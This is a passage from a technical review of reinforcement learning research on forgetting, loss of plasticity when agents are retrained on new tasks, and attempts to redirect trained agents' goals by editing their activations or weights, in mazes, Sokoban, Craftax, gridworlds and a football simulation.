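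The reward did not change in this study, because each dataset came from the same task as the fine-tuning. After a change of reward, the experimenter would have to measure both returns under the new reward and relabel the data before replaying them. The rule might then discard useful skills. For example, in Ms. Pac-Man with penalized dots, the pretrained policy scored badly but was still valuable for exploration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that return can miss useful knowledge when rewards are rare. In *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, their summary of the work, Li, Ni and colleagues report that the alternatives they tried, such as value estimates, were worse at predicting which method would do better.

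### Forgetting in language models

Recent work on large language models finds much less forgetting under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model's loss of earlier abilities depends on how far its outputs on the new task move from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute the advantage to training on the model's own current outputs rather than to an explicit KL penalty. Such training is not always enough, since PPO agents also learn from their own current behavior and forgot badly in NetHack. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large robot models, which take images and instructions as input, on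 a sequence of tasks and found little or no forgetting. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed any one of the large pretrained model, training on its own behavior, or low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change. However, the off-policy method in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) led to catastrophic forgetting in every run without a penalty for departing from the original model. Most of these studies measure whether old abilities survive, not whether they help with a new reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a model on several domains in sequence, warns that forgetting may still occur when a new reward sharply conflicts with an earlier one, for example when a model once rewarded for detailed reasoning must now answer very similar prompts concisely.

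## Loss of the ability to learn after a first task

Many agents trained on one task learn a second more slowly than a fresh network would, and some stop learning altogether. Forgetting alone should not cause this, because an agent that has forgotten everything about its first task should still learn about as fast as a fresh network. One explanation is that the trained networks have lost plasticity, the ability to fit new targets.

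### Definitions and measures

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, using an experiment with no exploration. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they built a fixed dataset with sampled states as inputs and estimates of the returns that followed as targets. They then trained one network on these datasets in order, for 1,000 iterations each. The network took longer and longer to fit them, although a freshly initialized network could fit every one. The targets changed because the policy did, even though the game's reward stayed the same, as happens for any critic while its agent improves.

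Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, say that a network has lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a fresh network's. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for any agent that does worse on a task after training on something else than it would have done without that training. Their definition covers every case of negative transfer, so it doesn't separate a loss of the ability to learn from interference by an old goal.

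Researchers have proposed several causes that they can measure inside a network:

| Proposed cause | How researchers measure it | How it could slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive units | The share of units with a nonzero output on a batch of data, or the number whose average output is close to zero | Inactive units receive no corrections |
| Shrinking gradients | The size of the gradient over many updates, relative to its size early in training | The weights barely move, even when errors are large |
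| Growing weights | The average size of the weights | The weights drift far from their starting range, and more units become inactive |
| Reduced feature rank | The number of independent directions among the features of many states | The output layer has fewer distinct signals to combine |

Inactive units are common because most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. When the output is zero, the gradient for the weights leading into the unit is zero too. If training makes a unit's input zero or negative for every state the agent meets, no error, however large, can adjust those weights directly.

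Feature rank measures how redundant a network's features are. If a network has two features and one is always twice the other, the rank is 1 because the second feature adds no information. An output layer then cannot separate two states that differ only in some other way, even if a new reward depends on that difference.

None of these measures reliably identifies the cause of plasticity loss. Maheshwari and colleagues cite Lyle and others, who constructed counterexamples for each proposed measure in which its correlation with plasticity loss disappears or reverses. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is still unknown and, like most researchers, judge plasticity by performance.

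### Agents that cycle through Atari games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single Rainbow agent on a repeating sequence of five or ten Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and then moved to the next, keeping its weights and replay buffer. Some experiments ran for 2 billion interactions over 50 days. Moving between games changes the observations, dynamics and reward together, but returning to a game restores all three.

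The agent usually learned well on its first visit to a game. On later visits it learned more slowly and typically finished with a worse policy, and in some games it eventually stopped improving at all. Forgetting alone cannot explain this, because an agent that had only forgotten a game would relearn it as well as it did on the first visit. For their baseline, Abbas and colleagues repeated the first-visit learning curve instead of training new agents, and Rainbow fell below it. DQN showed the same decline, and Rainbow showed a milder one when it played each game for only 10 million frames at a time. Abbas and colleagues averaged five runs and present the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

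Cycling through modes of a single game gave mixed results. In Breakout, performance fell over successive visits, especially in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one mode. These results fit the mostly positive transfer between variants of these games in the fine-tuning experiments, and suggest that similar tasks do less damage to the agent's ability to learn.

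Abbas and colleagues measured the multi-game agent's network halfway through each visit to the game Alien. By the tenth visit, its weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% in an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. The multi-game agent's prediction error had grown large, so the small weight changes did not mean it had finished learning. Its gradients had collapsed almost to zero, and fewer than 1% of the units in the layers that estimate values were producing any output. The layers that process images stayed active, but the gradients used to update them have to pass back through the inactive layers.

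These measurements suggested a simple remedy, the concatenated ReLU (CReLU):

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(x) = [\max(0, x),\ \max(0, -x)]$$

An input of −3 gives 0 from an ordinary ReLU but the pair (0, 3) from a CReLU. One of the two outputs is active unless the input is exactly zero, so some gradient can get through. With CReLUs, Rainbow maintained or improved its scores on successive visits in all five games. Because doubling the outputs changes the size of the network, Abbas and colleagues tested one version with about twice as many weights and one with about half, and both kept their plasticity. CReLUs performed about as well as ReLUs in ordinary training on one game, so a general advantage over ReLUs does not explain these results.

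This is good evidence that a training problem caused much of the decline. The CReLU agent faced the same sequence of games and rewards, so any conflict between goals was still there, yet with its plasticity restored it could learn as a fresh network does. But it kept no visible skill from earlier visits and had to relearn each game every time. It fell increasingly behind an agent that trained on one game without interruption.

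### Plasticity loss in PPO

Rainbow learns values from a replay buffer, so its problems might not affect an agent that learns from its current policy's actions. Juliani and Ash tested such an agent, PPO, in small mazes where a blue jewel gives a reward of 1 and a red one gives a reward of -1. Training had ten rounds, with 100 mazes in each. They kept the reward rule fixed and tested three kinds of change between rounds. They shuffled the parts of the observation into a different order, replaced the 100 mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old ones.

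With scrambled observations or replacement mazes, the agent's training scores fell over the rounds, while an agent that reset all its weights before each round did better. The result for replacement mazes is more surprising, because earlier training made learning harder even though the task and goal stayed the same and every round drew its mazes from the same distribution. When the mazes accumulated, the old weights helped training performance somewhat, but the agent did worse than the resetting agent on unseen mazes.

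Across the remedies that Juliani and Ash compared, agents with larger weights and more dead units (ReLUs that never activate) scored lower. Neither gradient size nor the amount the weights changed had a significant linear relationship with performance, although weight change had tracked the decline in Abbas and colleagues' Atari agent. In a regression on all five measures they recorded, weight size still predicted performance in training but dead units did not, while only dead units predicted performance on test mazes. These are correlations, and the inconsistency between measures is another reason not to diagnose plasticity loss from any one of them.

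CReLUs helped when the mazes changed but not when the observations were scrambled. Resetting just the final layer failed in all three conditions. The remedies that worked best pull the weights gently back towards their starting range throughout training. One of them, soft shrink and perturb, applies this after every update:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh draw of random weights and $\beta$ is one millionth. With no other updates, a weight would keep about 37% of its original value after a million steps. Combining this with layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, gave the best results overall. The ranking of remedies was similar on CoinRun, the game that researchers also used to demonstrate goal misgeneralization.

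Some of the less drastic remedies also kept a benefit from earlier mazes. Juliani and Ash attribute the weaker results of ReDo, which resets dormant units, to its failure to benefit from the positive transfer available when mazes were replaced or accumulated. The reward was the same in every maze, so this is evidence that useful skill can survive a loss of plasticity, but not that it would help with a different goal.

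### Plasticity injection

An agent can stop improving because its network has lost plasticity or because it never finds better rewards. Resetting the network doesn't separate these explanations well, because a reset restores plasticity but also abruptly changes the agent's behavior, which may lead it to rewards it would otherwise have missed. Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection to restore plasticity without changing the network's current outputs.

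They split the network into an encoder, made of the early layers, and a head, made of the last two. At some point in training, they freeze the old head, whose weights are $\theta$. They then create a new head with random weights and make two identical copies of it. One copy, $\theta'_1$, learns from then on, while the other, $\theta'_2$, stays frozen. If $x$ is the encoder's output, the network's prediction becomes

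$$h_{\theta}(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

Suppose the old head gives an action a value of 5 and each new copy gives it 0.3. The prediction is 5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 5, the same as before. If training later raises the learning copy's output to 1.1, the prediction rises to 5.8. The new head therefore learns a correction to the old one. The encoder also keeps learning. The network has more weights, but the number it can train is unchanged, so extra trainable capacity cannot explain an improvement.

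To diagnose a stalled agent, an experimenter copies it, injects plasticity into the copy and continues training both. If only the copy improves, lost plasticity is the likely reason for the stall. Nikishin and colleagues did this with double DQN on 57 Atari games, using three seeds:

| Game | Before the injection | Effect of the injection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Score had stopped rising | Final score doubled | Plasticity lost by about 25 million frames |
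| Space Invaders | Score rising more and more slowly | Faster progress late in training | Plasticity declining from about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Score had stopped rising | None | Poor exploration |
| Robotank | Score rising normally | None | No plasticity problem |

Phoenix and Assault had similar plateaus with different causes. Assault changes at a score of about 2,800, and the agent then has to use an action that was irrelevant before. A fresh head did not help the agent discover that action.

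Plasticity injection helped more with higher learning rates and more updates per step, and less with larger networks. An experimenter's choice of these settings can therefore make plasticity loss more or less likely when the reward changes, even though the settings are unrelated to either the old or the new goal.

Nikishin and colleagues tested plasticity injection on single games with a fixed reward. If the reward changed, the frozen head would keep contributing its old values, and the new head would have to learn to cancel them. An improvement after injection would still point to lost plasticity, but a failure would be harder to interpret, since the agent would also keep its old behavior and might never reach the new reward.

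Juliani and Ash found that plasticity injection did worse than no remedy for PPO in their mazes. However, they applied it only to the final linear layers that output the policy and value. A sum of linear layers is another linear layer, so this version gave the network no new hidden units. Nikishin and colleagues applied it to a head that included a hidden layer, so the PPO result is weak evidence about their full method.

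### Harm that depends on the pair of tasks

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) found a case that doesn't fit a general loss of plasticity, which should make a network struggle with any later task. They trained a simulated robot arm for 3 million steps on each of three Meta-World tasks in turn: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall, and closing a window. The objects, dynamics and reward all changed between tasks.

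Both SAC and PPO learn the pushing and window tasks well from scratch. After training on the sweeping task, both failed completely to learn pushing, although nothing restricted how their weights could change. They then had much more success with the window task. A network that could no longer learn should not have recovered, though the window task may be easy enough for a damaged network to learn.

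The internal measures also conflicted. During the pushing task, the networks had many dormant units and low feature rank, which are signs of lost plasticity. But their weights were still changing a great deal and the loss still curved in many directions, which are signs that a network can learn. Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies, each aimed at one of these measures: ReDo, CReLUs, a penalty that preserves feature rank (InFeR), and a penalty that keeps the distribution of weights close to the initial one. None brought success at pushing close to that of an agent trained from scratch.

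They next selected 24 tasks that agents can learn from scratch and sorted them by name into eight groups, such as Push, Sweep and Plate. They tested 39 ordered pairings of groups with both algorithms and ten seeds, 780 runs in total. Negative transfer was common, and worse for PPO than for SAC. With SAC, it rarely occurred when either task came from the Plate group. Push tasks did little harm to learning of the tasks that followed them, but were often learned less well when they came second. Sweep tasks showed negative transfer in both positions.

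They found similar variation in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a cart with a pole and a fish. Some of the task pairs change the agent's body as well as its goal. With SAC, learning to hold the fish upright rarely harmed the next task, but the agent often learned it poorly after another task. The later conference version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), reports that methods designed to increase positive transfer also failed to solve the problem.

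These results differ greatly from those on the 100 pairs of robot tasks, where reusing SAC's networks and exploration policy mostly helped. The difference is partly due to the measure. Ahn and colleagues score transfer as the success rate of fine-tuning minus that of training from scratch. They chose tasks on which training from scratch nearly always succeeds, so the score can barely rise above zero, and faster learning has little effect on it. However, the measure cannot explain complete failures. Their agents also trained for three times as long on each task, and their networks had two hidden layers, compared with four in the other study. Either difference could have made loss of plasticity more likely, but no experiment has isolated their effects.

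### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset and Distill (R&D), trains a fresh network on each task and copies what it learns into a second network. An online actor and critic learn the current task with SAC or PPO. The trained actor then generates a set of states and actions, and an offline actor learns from this data to copy the trained actor without acting in the environment. The method saves a small sample of the data, resets the online actor and critic to random weights, and moves to the next task.

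To keep the offline actor from forgetting, its loss combines the new task with samples from the old ones:

$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}_\tau} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{offline}}\big) + \sum_{s \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{offline}} \,\|\, \pi^*_k\big)$$

Here $\pi^*_\tau$ is the online actor that has just learned task $\tau$, $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is its data, and $\mathcal{M}$ holds saved samples from each earlier task $k$. The main experiments used a million samples from the new task and 10,000 from each earlier task. Reducing the 10,000 to 1,000 made no noticeable difference.

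Ahn and colleagues compared R&D with other methods on three sequences of eight tasks. They built the Easy sequence from pairs that had shown no negative transfer and the Hard one to include six pairs that had. For the Random sequence, they shuffled eight tasks. ClonEx is the ClonEx-SAC method from the robot-task experiments, and for PPO only its cloning part applies. The table gives the average difference in success rate from training each task from scratch:

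| Method | SAC, Easy | SAC, Hard | SAC, Random | PPO, Easy | PPO, Hard | PPO, Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.500 | −0.193 | −0.379 | −0.624 | −0.425 |
| ClonEx | −0.057 | −0.513 | −0.276 | −0.425 | −0.608 | −0.438 |
| ClonEx with CReLUs | −0.196 | −0.558 | −0.213 | −0.325 | −0.610 | −0.275 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.117 | −0.503 | −0.232 | −0.075 | −0.462 | −0.286 |
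| R&D | −0.002 | −0.041 | −0.014 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

On the Hard sequence, fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points with SAC and 62 with PPO. R&D removed nearly all of this loss. The researchers chose the Hard task pairs for their negative effect on learning, so these figures don't measure how common the loss is, but losses were also substantial on the Random sequence.

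On the Hard sequence with SAC, ClonEx's success on old tasks fell by only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.504 for fine-tuning, but it was no better than fine-tuning at learning new tasks. In the earlier sequences where cloning restored transfer, the new task contained the old skill. Here the new tasks mostly don't, so preserving old behavior brings little benefit.

The plasticity remedies helped in some cases. For example, InFeR reduced PPO's loss on the Easy sequence from 0.425 to 0.075. Lost plasticity was therefore probably part of the problem, though these remedies were far from enough on the Hard sequence.

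### Lost plasticity or interference from the first task

Variation between task pairs doesn't by itself prove that a particular skill interferes with a particular new task. Suppose task A damages a network and task B doesn't, while task X needs a healthy network and task Y can be learned with a damaged one. Only learning X after A would fail, even though the damage is unrelated to the content of either goal. Sweep tasks could fit this account, since they tend to harm many later tasks and to suffer after many earlier ones. A crossed pattern, in which A harms X but not Y while B harms Y but not X, would be better evidence of specific interference.

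Another experiment by Ahn and colleagues gives stronger evidence of interference. They modified Progress & Compress, an older method that uses one network to learn the current task and another to store earlier tasks. An "adaptor" feeds features from the second network into the first. On the sequence of sweeping, then pushing, then closing a window, they reset the learning network before each task to restore its full plasticity. It still struggled to learn pushing when the adaptor supplied old features, but succeeded when they removed the adaptor. Without a reset, it failed with or without the adaptor.

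The new network started with random weights after the reset, so lost plasticity cannot explain its failure, and the old policy's habits can't readily explain it either. Something about the old features, or about receiving extra inputs through an adaptor, made the task harder to learn. Feeding in features from an untrained network could have separated these two possibilities. The result also comes from one sequence of tasks with SAC.

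Old features can interfere with a new task even if the agent has not stored its old goal. Features learned for sweeping might omit the position of a wall because there was no wall during sweeping, and this would hinder pushing regardless of what the arm had been rewarded for. An experimenter could test for a stored goal by keeping the same objects and varying the arm's first reward. If the harm to the second task stayed the same, the old goal would not be responsible. If the harm grew as the first and second rewards conflicted more, that would support the idea that the agent had stored its old goal.

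The success of R&D, like that of any reset, shows that something in the old weights interfered with learning, but not what it was or whether anything else in them was reusable. R&D scores close to zero because each online network trains from scratch, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot use earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. An intervention would have to keep some of the old weights and outperform a fresh network to show that those weights contained reusable skill.

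### Resets without a drop in performance

Later work tries to keep more of what a reset erases. Maheshwari and colleagues presented AltNet at a conference in May 2026. It uses two networks that share a replay buffer. The active network acts and learns, while the passive one learns from the buffer without acting. At regular intervals, AltNet resets the active network and the two swap roles, so a newly reset network trains for a while before it acts.

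They tested AltNet with SAC on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, for a million steps with ten seeds. The table gives the average area under the learning curve across the four tasks. Standard resets replace the only network, and the ensemble method resets one network at a time but lets it influence actions immediately:

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
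| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Standard resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet avoided the sharp drops that followed resets in the other two methods. Shrinking its two networks to the combined size of one SAC network gave nearly identical results, so the gain didn't come from added size. The task and reward stayed the same throughout, so the gain reflects restored plasticity rather than transfer. Experience passes from one network to the next through the buffer. After a change of reward, AltNet could in principle relabel this experience and reuse it, but each reset would still erase the skill stored in the old weights.

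### Keeping an archive of policies

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) presents TeLAPA, a method that keeps the old skills and gives the agent many starting points. TeLAPA trains a policy with PPO on each task, then makes many small random changes to the policy's weights. For each task, it saves about 256 altered policies that still do the task well but behave differently from one another.

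When a new task arrives, TeLAPA picks a varied set of candidate policies from all its archives. It starts with one that scored highly on its original task, then repeatedly adds the policy whose behavior differs most from those already chosen. It trains each candidate briefly on the new task. Among those that finish close to the best score, it continues with the one that improved most readily.

Lillo and Cheney tested TeLAPA on a series of MiniGrid tasks, such as picking up objects and unlocking doors, and later returned to them. The layouts and objects changed along with the goal. TeLAPA learned more of the tasks than methods that preserve a single policy, and recovered faster on tasks it had seen before. The best policy for an old task was often a worse starting point for a new task than a close variant that behaved similarly.

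Most fine-tuning experiments start from a single final policy, so some of their failures may reflect a poor choice among similarly skilled policies. If a close variant of the policy learns the new task quickly, training on the old goal cannot have made the skill itself unusable. However, finding such a variant uses data from the new task, and a fair comparison with training from scratch has to count that data.

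## Changing a trained agent's goal by editing its activations or weights

Editing a trained agent's activations or weights tests whether its skill is separate from its goal more directly than retraining it on a new reward does. The learning curve during retraining depends on what the network had already stored, but also on effects of the further training, such as forgetting and poor exploration. If the agent stores skill and goal separately, a small edit in the right place should redirect its behavior without reducing its competence. Otherwise, an edit large enough to change the goal should also damage the skill.

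In the corridor with two exits, for example, changing one weight in the network with two features is enough to redirect the agent from every state, while doing the same with the table of action values requires changing at least one entry for every state.

Researchers can try to change a trained agent's goal by editing its weights, which it learns in training, or its activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. Much of this work draws on "retargeting the search," which Wentworth proposed in 2022. If an AI system contains a general process for finding ways to reach a goal, engineers could give that process a different goal and leave the rest of the system alone. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* points out that they would need to know both which goal they want and how the system encodes it. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret,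 because the experimenter may have edited a part of the network that doesn't encode the goal.

### Moving the target of a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right, which is an example of goal misgeneralization. The reward rule and the dynamics are the same as in training, and only the cheese's placement differs.

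In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps to it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the group's first write-up, warns against describing the agent as simply wanting the cheese and the corner, because in some mazes it goes to neither.

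The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with ones recorded in other mazes. When the other maze had cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore mainly encode the cheese's location, but also some other information.

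A much smaller edit could also redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured control with the average probability per step of following the shortest path to a target:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and the $a_i$ are the actions along the path. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These scores can make control look better than it is. With a score of 0.647, the agent follows a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time.

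The edits controlled the agent less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner, so the agent's old habit of going to that corner still influenced it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

Another edit subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more. These edits seem to change where the network registers cheese, or whether it registers any, rather than how it responds to cheese. They are good evidence that one navigation skill can serve many destinations, but weaker evidence that the goal can be replaced, because the agent still went to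 wherever the cheese seemed to be. Trying to make the agent avoid cheese would be a harder test of whether its goal can be replaced.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to an agent with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, and then takes a gem. After training with PPO, it took the blue key 93% of the time in a test maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to any of the four objects. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers, it took the green key 94% of the time and still navigated well. The other targets were harder to select. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer made it take the red key 52% of the time, and the best edit for the gem, in the first layer, worked 50% of the time.

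In this network, strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has not yet visited, and they rise towards zero as it collects objects. Adding a constant to them therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. The edit moves the agent forward in a sequence it has learned, and all four targets were part of its training. Most of the results come from a single saved copy of one small network.

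### Planning in Sokoban agents

An agent that plans might seem easier to redirect than one that follows habits, because it could in principle plan towards any goal. Researchers have looked for planning in model-free agents that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The agents use a recurrent network called DRC, which applies the same three layers three times before each action.

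Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from an agent's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the raw observation, so the network had computed something about its future moves. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

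To test whether these plans guide behavior, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favor the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by walking the long route in 98.8% of cases and by pushing a box along it in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal of getting every box onto a target.

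Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried to edit several kinds of information on much harder levels. The table shows how often each edit changed the agent's action as intended:

| Information edited | On average | With the most favorable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
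| Next box to be moved | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Of the targets in this list, the agent's plan is the closest to a goal, and editing it had the least effect. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed and followed a better one. They also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the mechanism in more detail. The network has channels that store future moves directly, one direction per channel. Some of its weights start short paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend these paths square by square until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it. The weights that extend paths encode how each move changes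 a position, so they form part of a model of the dynamics, although the training algorithm was model-free. This knowledge would stay correct if the reward changed. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also show that its internal values differ from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the activations along a path do not fall as the path gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because they finish connecting first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

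As this example shows, finding a planner doesn't establish that its goal can be replaced. The agent's preference for short routes comes from how the planning process runs, so if a new reward favored long routes, there would be no stored penalty per step to reverse. Similarly, the weights that start paths at targets help define what the agent plans for. An edit might make the network register a target in a different square, as with the cheese, but making the agent keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing the planning process itself. None of these edits gives the agent a new reward, so the studies don't show whether its knowledge of movement would be useful for a different goal.

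### Grafting new goals in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a more direct test, from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS 7.0). It uses Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the researcher hoped an agent might learn a general ability to pursue different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for 1 billion steps.

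The first attempt to redirect the agent used its activations. Linear probes on the activations accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with, but probes on the raw observation did about as well. Editing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

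The researcher concludes that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly. The probe results alone are weak evidence for this, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious. A probe trained on the network could therefore do no better than one trained on the observation, even if the network represents its goal. The failed edits are stronger evidence, but they rule out only goals stored along the directions the probes found.

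In the second approach, the researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on 12 new rewards, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. The game's dynamics and observations stayed the same. Four of the rewards were for killing a particular creature, four for gathering a particular material, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava.

The researcher then copied into the original agent only the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, a procedure called grafting. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fully fine-tuned one. For example, after a graft of 50,000 weights, the agent could pursue torch-making for its own sake.

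Further comparisons suggest that the changed weights are related to the particular goals. Fine-tuning on the same reward with five different random seeds changed many of the same weights, whereas five random selections would share almost none. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, as expected if they adjust shared combat skills. When the researcher grafted the weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both.

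The study suggests that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that training can strengthen, but no general long-range reasoning that could serve any goal. For example, fine-tuning on coal may only make the agent's existing coal-gathering habits more likely to take over. This fits the failed activation edits and the lack of a common set of weights usable for any goal. However, the grafts don't test reasoning directly, since a planner with a separate preference for each material might also need only small changes to pursue coal.

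The choice of rewards makes positive results easier to get. Ten of the 12 new rewards reinforced things that the original reward already reinforced the first time the agent did them in an episode. The other two reinforced actions that help the agent move around. In most cases, the agent probably needed to repeat a familiar action more often rather than learn a new one. A sparse change in the weights may therefore mean that the agent had little to learn, not that the network stores goals separately from skills.

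The fine-tuning procedure may also have contributed to the sparsity, because its heavy penalty on weight changes favors solutions close to the original network. The penalty resembles the retention methods that prevented forgetting in NetHack, so it may also have helped preserve the agent's skills. The number of weights in a graft doesn't measure how easy it is to find, since identifying the right weights took 50 million steps under each new reward.

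This is preliminary work on one agent, and it doesn't measure transfer because it compares the grafted agents only with the original and fine-tuned ones, not with agents trained from scratch. It does show that small changes can redirect existing skills towards several related rewards, which is evidence that the skills aren't tied to the exact mixture of rewards the agent trained on. A reward that penalized one of the agent's usual achievements would better test whether the skills can be separated from their original purpose.

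### Objectives introduced after training

More recent work starts from a new objective and computes an edit that serves it. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, score a batch of the agent's behavior with a new reward and compute a single vector to add to its activations:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big], \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

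Here $h$ is the activations, $o_t$ is the observation, $G_t$ is the return under the new reward and $b$ is an average return used as a baseline. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the activations to make the chosen action more likely. The vector therefore shifts toward actions that led to above-average returns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. This form of the equation is for data from the agent's own policy. The weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original behavior.

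In a small gridworld, an agent trained only to reach a goal could take an upper or a lower route. The researchers then introduced a reward for one route or the other, without changing the dynamics or observations. The table shows how often the agent took the rewarded route:

| Method | Upper route rewarded | Lower route rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
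| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The edit redirected the agent without making it much worse at navigating, since its paths stayed almost as short. Contrastive activation addition failed because it uses the average difference between activations on the two routes. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are identical. Any difference comes from later states, which are results of the choice rather than causes of it. The Craftax edits could have had a similar problem, since a direction that predicts an agent's next achievement does not necessarily cause it.

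The method also worked in a football simulation, but less consistently. For a team that usually pressed its opponents, the edit raised the average number of completed passes per match from 6 to about 30, although the number varied greatly between matches. Fine-tuning with the same limit on how far the policy could change gave 5. In other cases, the edit had the opposite of the intended effect. Another team's completed passes fell from 70 to 28 when the researchers used its own matches to compute a vector for more passing.

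The agents already showed the behaviors that these new objectives required. The gridworld agent already took the upper route 43% of the time, and the football team already passed occasionally. Neither these tests nor the Craftax grafts used a goal unrelated to anything the agent did in training. The results show that researchers can change how often an agent uses its existing behaviors, but not that the agent can use its skills for an entirely new goal.

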